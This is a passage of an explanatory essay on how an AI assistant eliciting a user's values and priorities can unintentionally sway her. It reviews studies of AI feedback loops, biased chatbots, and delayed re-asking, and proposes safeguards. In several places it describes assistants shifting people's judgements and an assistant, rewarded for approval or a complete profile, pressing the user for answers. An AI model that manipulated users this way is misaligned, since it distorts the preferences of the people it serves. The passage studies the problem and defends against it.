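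Telling people what an AI has inferred is the best-tested safeguard. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, it improved predictions in three of four comparisons. But it can lead people to adopt the AI's picture of them. One participant in *AI and My Values* said they might answer in a "more opinionated" way next time, as the AI had. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI trained to be biased. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. Ana's assistant should therefore ask for her own account before showing its version, and keep both so that there is a record of what she first thought if she changes her mind.

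Warning people that an AI might sway them seems to do little. Rahman and colleagues summarise research on biased writing assistants in which most people were unaware of the influence, and warnings did not reduce it.

A developer could also have someone with no stake in the answers write the questions. That would rule out a company that earns a commission on couriers and an assistant whose reward depends on Ana's approval. It would remove the incentive Carroll and colleagues describe at the point where it does the most harm. None of these experiments tested this approach, and Rahman's results suggest that it wouldn't be enough, since chatbots with no position to promote still shifted people's priorities.

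Comparing several interviews can reveal an AI's influence if the interviews are likely to pull the person in opposite directions. Rahman and colleagues used chatbots from three companies, and all three moved people in nearly the same direction. If Ana gave each of them the same answer, the agreement might reflect a bias they share. It would be more informative to compare an interview that begins with what she could do with a free hour and one that begins with what she could do with the money. Researchers have tested opposite wordings for single questions, but these studies did not test them for whole interviews about values.

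There is indirect support for asking a person again after a delay. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured faded within the session, so even a short wait would have removed most of it. The moral judgements that lasted two weeks show that waiting doesn't remove every influence. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a study of 124 people who discussed moral dilemmas with a chatbot, also used a two-week gap, to make people less likely to repeat answers from memory. A gap of that length seems sensible for Ana's lasting priorities, and the assistant should hide its own figure until she has answered. If her view has changed back, the assistant should discard the first answer she gave after the conversation. If the new view has lasted, she may have learned something or the influence may have persisted, so the assistant should ask her what changed her mind.

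Finally, the assistant should accept "I don't know". Moral Graph Elicitation let participants answer "not sure" when comparing values, but Klingefjord and colleagues did not test whether this made the results more accurate. "Not sure" is different from the "about equal" reply that Bıyık and colleagues allowed, from which the assistant can estimate roughly what an hour is worth. If Ana doesn't know whether she would pay $25, the assistant shouldn't record $25 or treat her answer as indifference. It can offer to help her think it through, or keep asking before each purchase. A developer who rewards the assistant for completing her profile would give it a reason to press her for a number.
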